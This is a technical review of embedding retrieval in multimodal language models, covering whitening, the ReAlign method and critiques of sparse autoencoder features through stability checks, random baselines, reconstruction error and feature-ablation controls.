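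Developers can more safely make a search engine ignore a direction if they know what the direction represents. Mu and Viswanath found that the top components of word vectors largely reflect how common a word is. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant entries respond to full stops and to the first token of the input.

Mean pooling could make the similarity of two embeddings depend partly on the length of the inputs if an entry reacts only to the first token. For example, an entry that is 300 at the first token and zero everywhere else averages 30 over 10 tokens but 20 over 15. Nobody has reported whether this happens in the models that Feng and colleagues studied.

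Part of the harmful subspace may also come from choosing the next word. Zhu and colleagues got better embeddings from Qwen2.5-VL by skipping the final feed-forward block. They also compared the hidden states for 250 pairs of synonyms, whose cosine similarity was around 94% in most layers and fell to 87% after that block. A model needs to distinguish between synonyms to generate text, but the difference is mostly irrelevant to search. Taking embeddings from before the block and repeating the removal would show how much of the harmful subspace comes from the block.

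The format of the input matters too. *Fusion Embedding*, a 2026 paper on one embedding space for text, images, video and audio, used text embeddings from a frozen language model and trained the audio side to match them. With plain text as input, the captions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.946, and standardising each entry raised Recall@10 from 47.5% to 59.0%. With the input format the language model was designed for, the mean similarity was only 0.61 to 0.64, and recall was 59.3% without standardising, about the same as for plain text with it. Standardising then added 3.3 points. Some of the distractors in Qwen3-VL might likewise disappear with a better prompt.

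### Whitening and ReAlign

Whitening corrects all directions at once. It subtracts the average embedding $\mu$, finds the principal components of what remains, and divides the embedding's value along each component by the standard deviation along that component. All directions then have the same variance. In the bicycle example, if half of all inputs contain a bicycle and half, independently, contain a horse, the right caption gets a similarity of 0.33 and the wrong one −0.33. The right caption now scores higher because the nuisance entry, though still present, is no longer larger than the others.

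The weakness of whitening is that it enlarges small directions as much as it shrinks large ones. A component with a standard deviation of 0.01 may contain only noise, and whitening multiplies it by 100. ReAlign, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, limits this by first moving all variances towards their mean:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\beta)\,\Sigma + \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

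$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, $d$ is the number of entries in each embedding, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the variances are 9 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the adjusted variances are 7 and 3. Ordinary whitening would shrink the higher-variance direction by a factor of three relative to the other, while ReAlign shrinks it by a factor of about 1.5.

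If $\hat\Sigma = U\Lambda U^{\top}$ is the decomposition into principal directions $U$ and variances $\Lambda$, the new embedding is

$$e = \frac{U(\Lambda+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}(\bar h-\mu)}{\lVert U(\Lambda+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}(\bar h-\mu)\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean-pooled embedding and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The final multiplication by $U$ turns the result back to the original axes. This variant is called ZCA whitening.

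ReAlign computes $\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ separately for queries and candidates. It uses the whole collection for candidates and a sample from the training set for queries, because queries arrive a few at a time. It needs no labels or further training of the model. In a search for captions, using separate averages also removes the different offsets of images and texts, as the method of Li and colleagues does.

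The next table compares the methods on the same COCO task as before, again by Recall@1 in per cent.

| Model | Before | Removal of top features | PCA | ZCA whitening | ReAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 5.60 | 13.16 | 38.05 | 44.58 | 46.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.71 | 17.04 | 30.22 | 35.57 | 38.96 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 5.94 | 23.18 | 37.43 | 40.71 | 42.76 |
| Chameleon-7B | 1.79 | 9.02 | 12.92 | 19.41 | 21.38 |

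In every model, all the methods based on the covariance matrix did better than removing the top SAE features. Most of ReAlign's gain comes from whitening itself, since adjusting the variances adds only two to three and a half points to plain ZCA whitening.

The difference between PCA and ZCA is harder to explain. If PCA here means whitening without the final rotation back to the original axes, and both methods use the same statistics for queries and candidates, the two should give identical cosine similarities, because rotating every vector in the same way does not change the angles between them. The two baselines must therefore differ in some other way, such as the number of components they keep, which Feng and colleagues do not specify.

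They also varied $\beta$ on COCO and CIRR, which comes closest to a missing control. At $\beta = 1$ all variances are equal before whitening, so the method only subtracts the average and scales the result to length 1. Results were good between 0.1 and 0.6 and got worse at both extremes. This suggests that reducing the variation along high-variance directions improves results more than subtracting the average alone, as in the example with the nuisance entry.

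### What the success of whitening implies

On M-BEIR, ReAlign raised Qwen2-VL's average score from 6.82 to 34.69, which is between the scores of CLIP and SigLIP. Qwen3-VL reached 33.49, PaliGemma 2 reached 31.83 and Chameleon reached 23.81. The contrastive models were tested without this correction, so the comparison does not show how they would do after whitening. The gains differ greatly between tasks. The table gives Recall@5 for Qwen2-VL, in per cent.

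| Query | Candidates | Before | ReAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Paragraphs (WebQA) | 18.98 | 64.59 |
| Question | Photographs with text (WebQA) | 2.19 | 66.43 |
| Photograph | Captions (COCO) | 15.44 | 72.62 |
| News photograph | Captions (VisualNews) | 1.21 | 15.53 |
| Photograph | Near-identical photographs (NIGHTS) | 25.80 | 28.39 |
| Photograph and question | Photographs with text (OVEN) | 0.16 | 48.03 |

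ReAlign improved the retrieval of paragraphs for written questions by more than 45 points. This task involves no images, so the models must have a more general fault that also affects plain text. The gain was small on NIGHTS, which hardly separates good retrievers from bad ones.

On news photographs, however, Qwen2-VL reached only 15.53% after the correction, far below CLIP's 41.3%. Matching a news photograph with its caption often requires knowing the person or event shown. The embedding may lack this information or hold it in a form that rescaling cannot recover.

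Feng and colleagues present ReAlign as a consequence of their SAE analysis, but its formulas contain no features, modality scores or attribution scores. Whitening treats a text feature, an image feature and a meaningless offset alike if they have the same mean and variance. Its success is good evidence that some directions are too large for cosine similarity to work well, but not that these directions represent text or link text with images.

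It also does not show that crowding itself is the problem. Whitening spreads out the embeddings of almost any model. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, a 2026 study of bias in word embeddings, whitening lowered the mean cosine similarity of GPT-2's vectors from 0.997 to nearly zero and brought all seven models to 0.04 or below. But whitening worsened the text models that Ren and colleagues tested. Spreading embeddings out improves search only if the directions that lose influence matter less for the task than those that gain it. This seems to be true of Qwen3-VL and the other untuned models.

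The SAE analysis could still add something, because whitening does not explain what the large directions mean. A first step would be to measure how far the subspace that Feng and colleagues removed coincides with the top principal components. If the columns of $P_k$ are the first $k$ components, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert V_r^{\top}P_k\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the removed subspace contains all $k$ components. For a random subspace it would be about 0.08 in Qwen3-VL, if $r$ is 328. A value close to 1 would mean that the attribution score had led to directions that a standard calculation finds without it.

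A more demanding test would combine the two methods by whitening the embeddings first and then removing the directions of the top features, transformed in the same way. If this improved results further, it would show that the attribution score identifies harmful directions that size alone does not reveal.

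## How far the features can be trusted as parts of the model

Feng and colleagues improved search by removing the directions of the top features from the embeddings. Their explanation goes further than this result by treating the features as parts that the model relies on to connect images with text during generation. But an SAE can contain features that the model never uses.

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims about a feature: that the SAE has recovered a direction from which the model builds its hidden states, that a description such as "surfboards" correctly predicts when the feature fires, that the model uses the feature in its own computation, and that the feature is useful for a task such as classifying texts. Some of these claims can be true of a feature even when others are false.

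Their survey covers work up to 12 October 2026 and grades the evidence that each claim needs. They count features firing together as weak evidence that the features play a role in the model's computation, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also needs controls for reconstruction error and for other ways the intervention could have worked. By this standard, the overlap between energy and bridge scores is weak evidence that linking features help a model write.

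### Training the autoencoder again

An SAE usually starts from random weights, so training it again with a different random seed is a simple way to check its features. A feature that appears in only one run is more likely to be an accident of training.

The five SAEs that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained on SigLIP 2 had an average stability of 0.16 over all 4,096 features, and 0.92 over the 512 most energetic ones when weighted by energy. To compute stability, they paired every feature in one dictionary with exactly one feature in another, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, and averaged over the pairs:

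$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i^{\top} d'_{\pi(i)}$$

The score of 0.16 is close to chance. If the embeddings have 768 entries, as in the base version of SigLIP 2, the best pairing of two dictionaries of random directions would score about 0.12. With 4,096 candidates, nearly every direction has a match that points slightly the same way by chance.

The 0.92 is less reassuring than it looks because a few very active features can determine a weighted average. If all 512 features had matches at 0.92, they would contribute 0.115 to the overall 0.16. The other 3,584 would then average about 0.05, which is worse than chance if all directions have length 1. Many of the 512 must therefore have matches well below 0.92. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also reported instability in SAEs for language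 models. Feng and colleagues describe no second run in their main text, so it is unclear how many of their top 328 features would reappear in one.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such variation is compatible with a fixed set of real features. They assume that every representation is an exact weighted sum of at most K directions from one large set. If the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can reconstruct the representations exactly with fewer active features per input. An exact dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2K of them on some input.

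If the model has a fixed set of features, an SAE too small to learn them all should learn the most common ones first, and larger SAEs should add rarer ones. This holds only if K is well chosen and no two features always appear together. Two SAEs could therefore agree on common features and differ on rare ones, even though all of these features exist in the model.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the same features recur in different SAEs, using two text embedding models and SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal components, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%.

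These results make it more plausible that common SAE features are properties of the model, at least for text embeddings. They give less support to features found in mean-pooled hidden states. An average over hundreds of tokens can contain far more than 50 features, so it doesn't fit the assumption of a sparse sum even if each token does.

In the MMDiff study, both runs of each SAE started from the same dictionary, which explains part of their agreement. But Batra and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.98 between runs for the ten spatial features they examined most closely. They chose these features partly because training had turned them to a cosine similarity of about 0.88 or less with their starting directions. If the two runs had turned them independently, the similarity between runs would be only about 0.77. The runs must have turned them in nearly the same way, so the new directions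 reflect something in the hidden states.

### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how good an SAE looks when it can't learn properly. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a text-only language model, and kept parts of them at or near their random starting values. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed random throughout training. In another, the encoder stayed random, so the SAE could learn only the threshold at which each feature fires and the direction it adds. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

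They compared these with normal SAEs on four common tests. The first was explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU. In the interpretability test, one language model described each feature from examples, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. The probing test measured how well the single best feature predicted a property such as the sentiment of a text. The editing test measured whether changing feature activations could alter one fact in the model's answers, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language Parisians speak.

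The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the normal ones. They explained 79% of the variance instead of 85%, scored 0.88 instead of 0.90 on interpretability, and sometimes did better at editing. However, soft-frozen directions are far from random, because they still have a lot of room to learn. Each can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value.

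The two fully frozen versions are a fairer comparison, and they did clearly worse on two tests. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, and their editing scores were 0.57 to 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. But on the probing test, the SAE with random directions matched the normal one at 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. With so many features to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any topic by chance. About 30% of the features in the random-encoder SAE also had interpretability scores above 0.7.

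A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as proof that SAEs don't work. Checking whether features recur across runs is a harder test for a random dictionary to pass, because two independent sets of random directions contain almost no close matches.

Feng and colleagues rely more on activation statistics than on labels, but the statistics also need a random baseline. If the hidden states of image and text tokens have different averages, a random encoder will produce features that favour one modality, and the Top-K cut-off will make many of them look exclusive to it. By symmetry, about as many should favour images as text. Training an SAE with a random encoder on Qwen3-VL would show how much of the modality plot arises without learned features, and whether the skew towards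 text remains.

Recurring features can still come from the input instead of the model's training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, the aggregate scores were similar to those for trained models. An untrained network's hidden states still depend on whether a word such as "surfboard" occurs in the input. To test this for text dominance, one could randomise the language model's weights in Qwen3-VL and keep its vision encoder. If most features still responded to text, the language model's training could not be the reason.

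### Simpler linear methods

Researchers who already know which property they are looking for can often find it without an SAE. They can train a linear probe or, more simply, take a difference in means, which is the average hidden state for inputs with the property minus the average for inputs without it.

Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAE features at first seemed to classify text better than ordinary probes, but the advantage shrank when the probes could also use all the tokens of a text. In a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, adding a difference-in-means direction to the hidden states scored 84.5 out of 100, while adding a direction derived from SAE features scored 42.3. The researchers had SAEs for only five layers and used different layers for the two methods, so the SAEs may not account for the whole gap.

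Batra and colleagues made a similar comparison in the MMDiff study, where they tried to improve PaliGemma 2's answers to spatial questions by adding directions to its hidden states. A single SAE direction raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average, and a difference in means at one layer raised it by 9.0. Differences in means at several layers raised it by 10.8 points. Adding the SAE direction to these brought the gain to 12.6, so the SAE direction helped, but most of the improvement came from the differences in means, which are simpler to compute.

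An SAE is more useful for discovering unknown features than for studying known ones. Studying text dominance partly requires such discovery, because text dominance concerns everything the model represents. The separation between images and text can be measured directly, without an SAE, as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

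The reconstruction $\hat h$ is never perfect, and the remainder is

$$e = h - \hat h$$

Energy, modality scores, bridge scores and attribution scores all come from the SAE's activations, so they describe the reconstruction $\hat h$, not the error $e$. Feng and colleagues report no reconstruction error, so it is unclear how much of the embeddings their statistics cover.

Even a small reconstruction error could contain much of the visual detail. Suppose embeddings vary along two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second. An SAE that reconstructs the first direction perfectly and omits the second has an FVU of only 0.01. Whitening gives both directions the same influence on similarity, so this SAE would miss half of the variation that a search on whitened embeddings uses.

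The success of whitening suggests that the real models may also hold some of the information that identifies the right caption in directions with little variance. SAE training favors these directions least, because leaving them out hardly changes the squared error.

Korznikov and colleagues showed on artificial data that an SAE can reconstruct its input well and still miss rare features. They built vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. In a realistic setting, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. The Top-K SAE recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%. They found almost exclusively the most common features.

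These results give more support to the features found by Feng and colleagues, who use Top-K, than to those found by Papadimitriou and colleagues, who mostly use BatchTopK. When all features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. But the SAEs in this test had the correct number of features and the correct number of active features per vector, and nobody knows either number for Qwen3-VL. Even Top-K missed more than half of the features in the realistic setting, and a feature for yaks or for the pattern on a surfboard would be among the most likely to be missed.

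The remainder does not matter for every task. In Rajaram and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA-NeXT answered questions almost as well from reconstructed image tokens as from the originals. But telling thousands of similar photographs apart may require detail that the reconstruction loses.

One could measure this by running the caption search on the original embeddings, on $\hat h$ and on $e$, whitening them each time. If $e$ alone ranked captions well, the SAE would have missed much of the information the search uses, and a count of its visual features would understate what the embeddings contain.

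### Removing features from a running model

The most direct test of whether a model uses a feature is to remove the feature while the model runs. Batra and colleagues did this for features related to spatial relations, reading text in images, and unsafe requests.

They first looked for features that had changed direction during multimodal training and were active when the model answered questions about images. Of these, they kept the ones whose firing rate was at least 5 percentage points higher on tokens in the target questions than on tokens in ordinary ones, and whose odds of firing were at least three times as high. The features also had to keep firing when a neutral prompt replaced the question. This left 711 candidates for spatial relations in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 in PaliGemma 2.

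To remove a feature with direction $v$, they subtracted the part of each vector $y$ that lies along it:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^{\top}v)\,v$$

They did this at three points in every layer (after the attention block, after the feed-forward block and at the layer's output) so that later steps could not restore the direction. They edited only text tokens. Like Feng and colleagues' removal on embeddings, the edit deletes everything along the direction.

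The features were removed one at a time. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the reported features, and the largest change any one of them caused on the general questions in VQAv2.

| Task | Model | Features | Average change on the task | Largest change on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | LLaVA-MORE | 10 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Spatial relations | PaliGemma 2 | 10 | −12.3 | 1.0 |
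| Spatial relations | InternVL3.5 | 8 | −14.6 | 1.5 |
| Reading text | PaliGemma 2 | 5 | −16.9 | 1.6 |

Removing a PaliGemma 2 feature for "right side of" had the largest effect, a drop of 30.6 points. Performance on general question answering hardly changed, so the edits did not simply damage the model as a whole.

Batra and colleagues also removed the same ten directions from a version of PaliGemma 2 from before instruction tuning. The loss averaged 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the tuned model. This supports the view that the tuned model had come to rely on these directions.

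These averages describe the features with the largest effects, each tested on questions that activated it strongly, so a typical candidate may matter less. For unsafe requests, the researchers did report an average over all 1,061 candidates. Removing one feature lowered the rate at which harmful requests succeeded by 9.7 points, compared with 18 to 28 points for the best feature in each category. A drop of 9.7 points is still a large effect for a single direction.

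### What the controls rule out

The small changes on VQAv2 matter because a generally damaged model would also answer fewer spatial questions correctly. When Batra and colleagues chose features only by how often they fired, removing them lowered spatial accuracy by 15.1 points, more than the full method did, but it also lowered general accuracy by 25.9 points. A narrower control used questions about non-spatial relations, such as whether a person wears or holds something. Removing the spatial features changed accuracy on these by at most 2.7 points in LLaVA-MORE and 1.5 in PaliGemma 2.

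Another control removed ten random features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2, which lowered spatial accuracy by an average of 0.5 points. This is a lenient comparison, because the ten selected features stood out among up to 1,400 candidates. But the random effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points. If they follow a normal distribution, even the largest loss among 1,400 features would be about 3 points, so selection can't explain the selected features' average loss of 12.3 points.

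The neutral prompts were meant to exclude features that respond only to words such as "left" or "above". The text-reading prompts were general, such as "What do you see in this picture?" The spatial prompts avoided direction words but still asked about layout, for example "Describe how the items are arranged." A feature passed if its activation exceeded 0.01 on at least one of five prompts. A feature for the general topic of arrangement could easily pass without containing any information about the picture.

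Batra and colleagues tested for such information by keeping the text fixed and changing the image. The table shows how much the features' average activation fell.

| Features | Another photograph | Plain grey image | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 7.2% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Reading text | 16.6% | 36.8% | 28.7% |

They conclude that the features depend on the image. The table supports this for the text-reading features, but the spatial features kept about 92% of their activation when there was nothing to see. Most of that activation must therefore come from the question or from the model's learned biases. Removing the spatial features may impair the model's understanding of "above" in the question more than its perception of where things are. The removal experiment is good evidence that the model uses the features, but much weaker evidence that they contain visual information.

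Feng and colleagues presumably trained their SAEs from random weights. Batra and colleagues trained an SAE this way for LLaVA-MORE and picked its top ten spatial features by how much more often they fired on spatial questions. All ten came from layer 5 and fired on every test question. Removing them raised accuracy by an average of 0.2 points.

The two SAEs aren't directly comparable, because this one was apparently trained on all tokens, whereas the one with the successful features was trained only on text tokens. The selection rule also can't rank features that all fire on every spatial question, so it may have missed better ones. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat activation statistics as evidence that the model uses a feature.

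Feng and colleagues ran no equivalent of these controls in the text-dominance study. They did not test whether removing the top features affects an unrelated task, whether the features stay active under different prompts, or how the features respond to a change of image. They also did not compare removing the features with removing random directions.

The image swap would be an especially informative test of the claim that text crowds out the image. One could give Qwen3-VL the same prompt with the original photograph and with a grey image, and compare the activations of text features at the prompt's tokens. If the activations hardly changed, that would support the claim. If many of them changed with the photograph, those features would be carrying visual information and should not be counted as evidence of text dominance.

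### Editing an embedding and editing the model

Feng and colleagues edited embeddings after the model had produced them. The only remaining step is to calculate cosine similarity, whose formula is known exactly. So if the right captions rise in the ranking after the edit, the removed directions must have been lowering their rank.

Their edit also avoids a common problem. Many researchers replace a hidden state with an edited reconstruction, which removes the remainder $e$ as well, so a change in behaviour may come from the lost remainder. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes:

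$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the activations before and after the edit, and $D$ turns activations into a sum of directions. Feng and colleagues also start from the original embedding $e$ and remove only the part along the chosen directions. A poor reconstruction could therefore have led them to choose the wrong directions, but it could not have caused the improvement in search.

Editing a finished embedding can't show what the directions do while the model generates text, and the same information may help one task and harm another. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of language identity. One group removed features for a text's language from embeddings so that a search would find documents in any language. Another group strengthened such information inside a model to make it answer in a chosen language. Feng and colleagues claim that linking features help generation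 and harm retrieval, but their intervention tests only retrieval.

Editing a running model can test effects on generation, because later layers process the edited hidden states and the answer may change, but the results are harder to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example, based on work by Makelov and colleagues, in which a hidden state has three entries and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. One input gives the hidden state (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and another gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The third entry causes the difference in output. The first entry also differs, but no later layer uses it, and the second is zero for both inputs.

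Suppose an SAE has a feature with the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. Copying the first input's component along this direction into the second input changes (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), and the output rises to 1. The feature therefore seems to control the output, although the model normally relies on the third entry alone. Removing the feature from the first input is just as misleading. It changes (2, 0, 1) to (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0 because the edit puts −1 into the second entry, which is normally empty.

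Removing a direction can also make it look unused when the model does use it. If a model represents the same information in two places, removing one copy may change nothing, even though the model uses both. Batra and colleagues reduce this risk by removing the direction at every layer, but the information could still survive along a different direction.

An experiment on generation would also need SAEs for layers before the last, where text tokens take in information from image tokens. One could train SAEs on the middle layers of Qwen3-VL, find the features with the highest bridge scores and remove them while the model describes COCO photographs. The same run would produce embeddings for a caption search.

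If suppressing the features improved retrieval but made the model's descriptions less accurate, and suppressing random features did neither, this would be direct evidence that generation and retrieval conflict. If retrieval improved and the descriptions stayed the same, the features would be harming retrieval without being of any use to the model.
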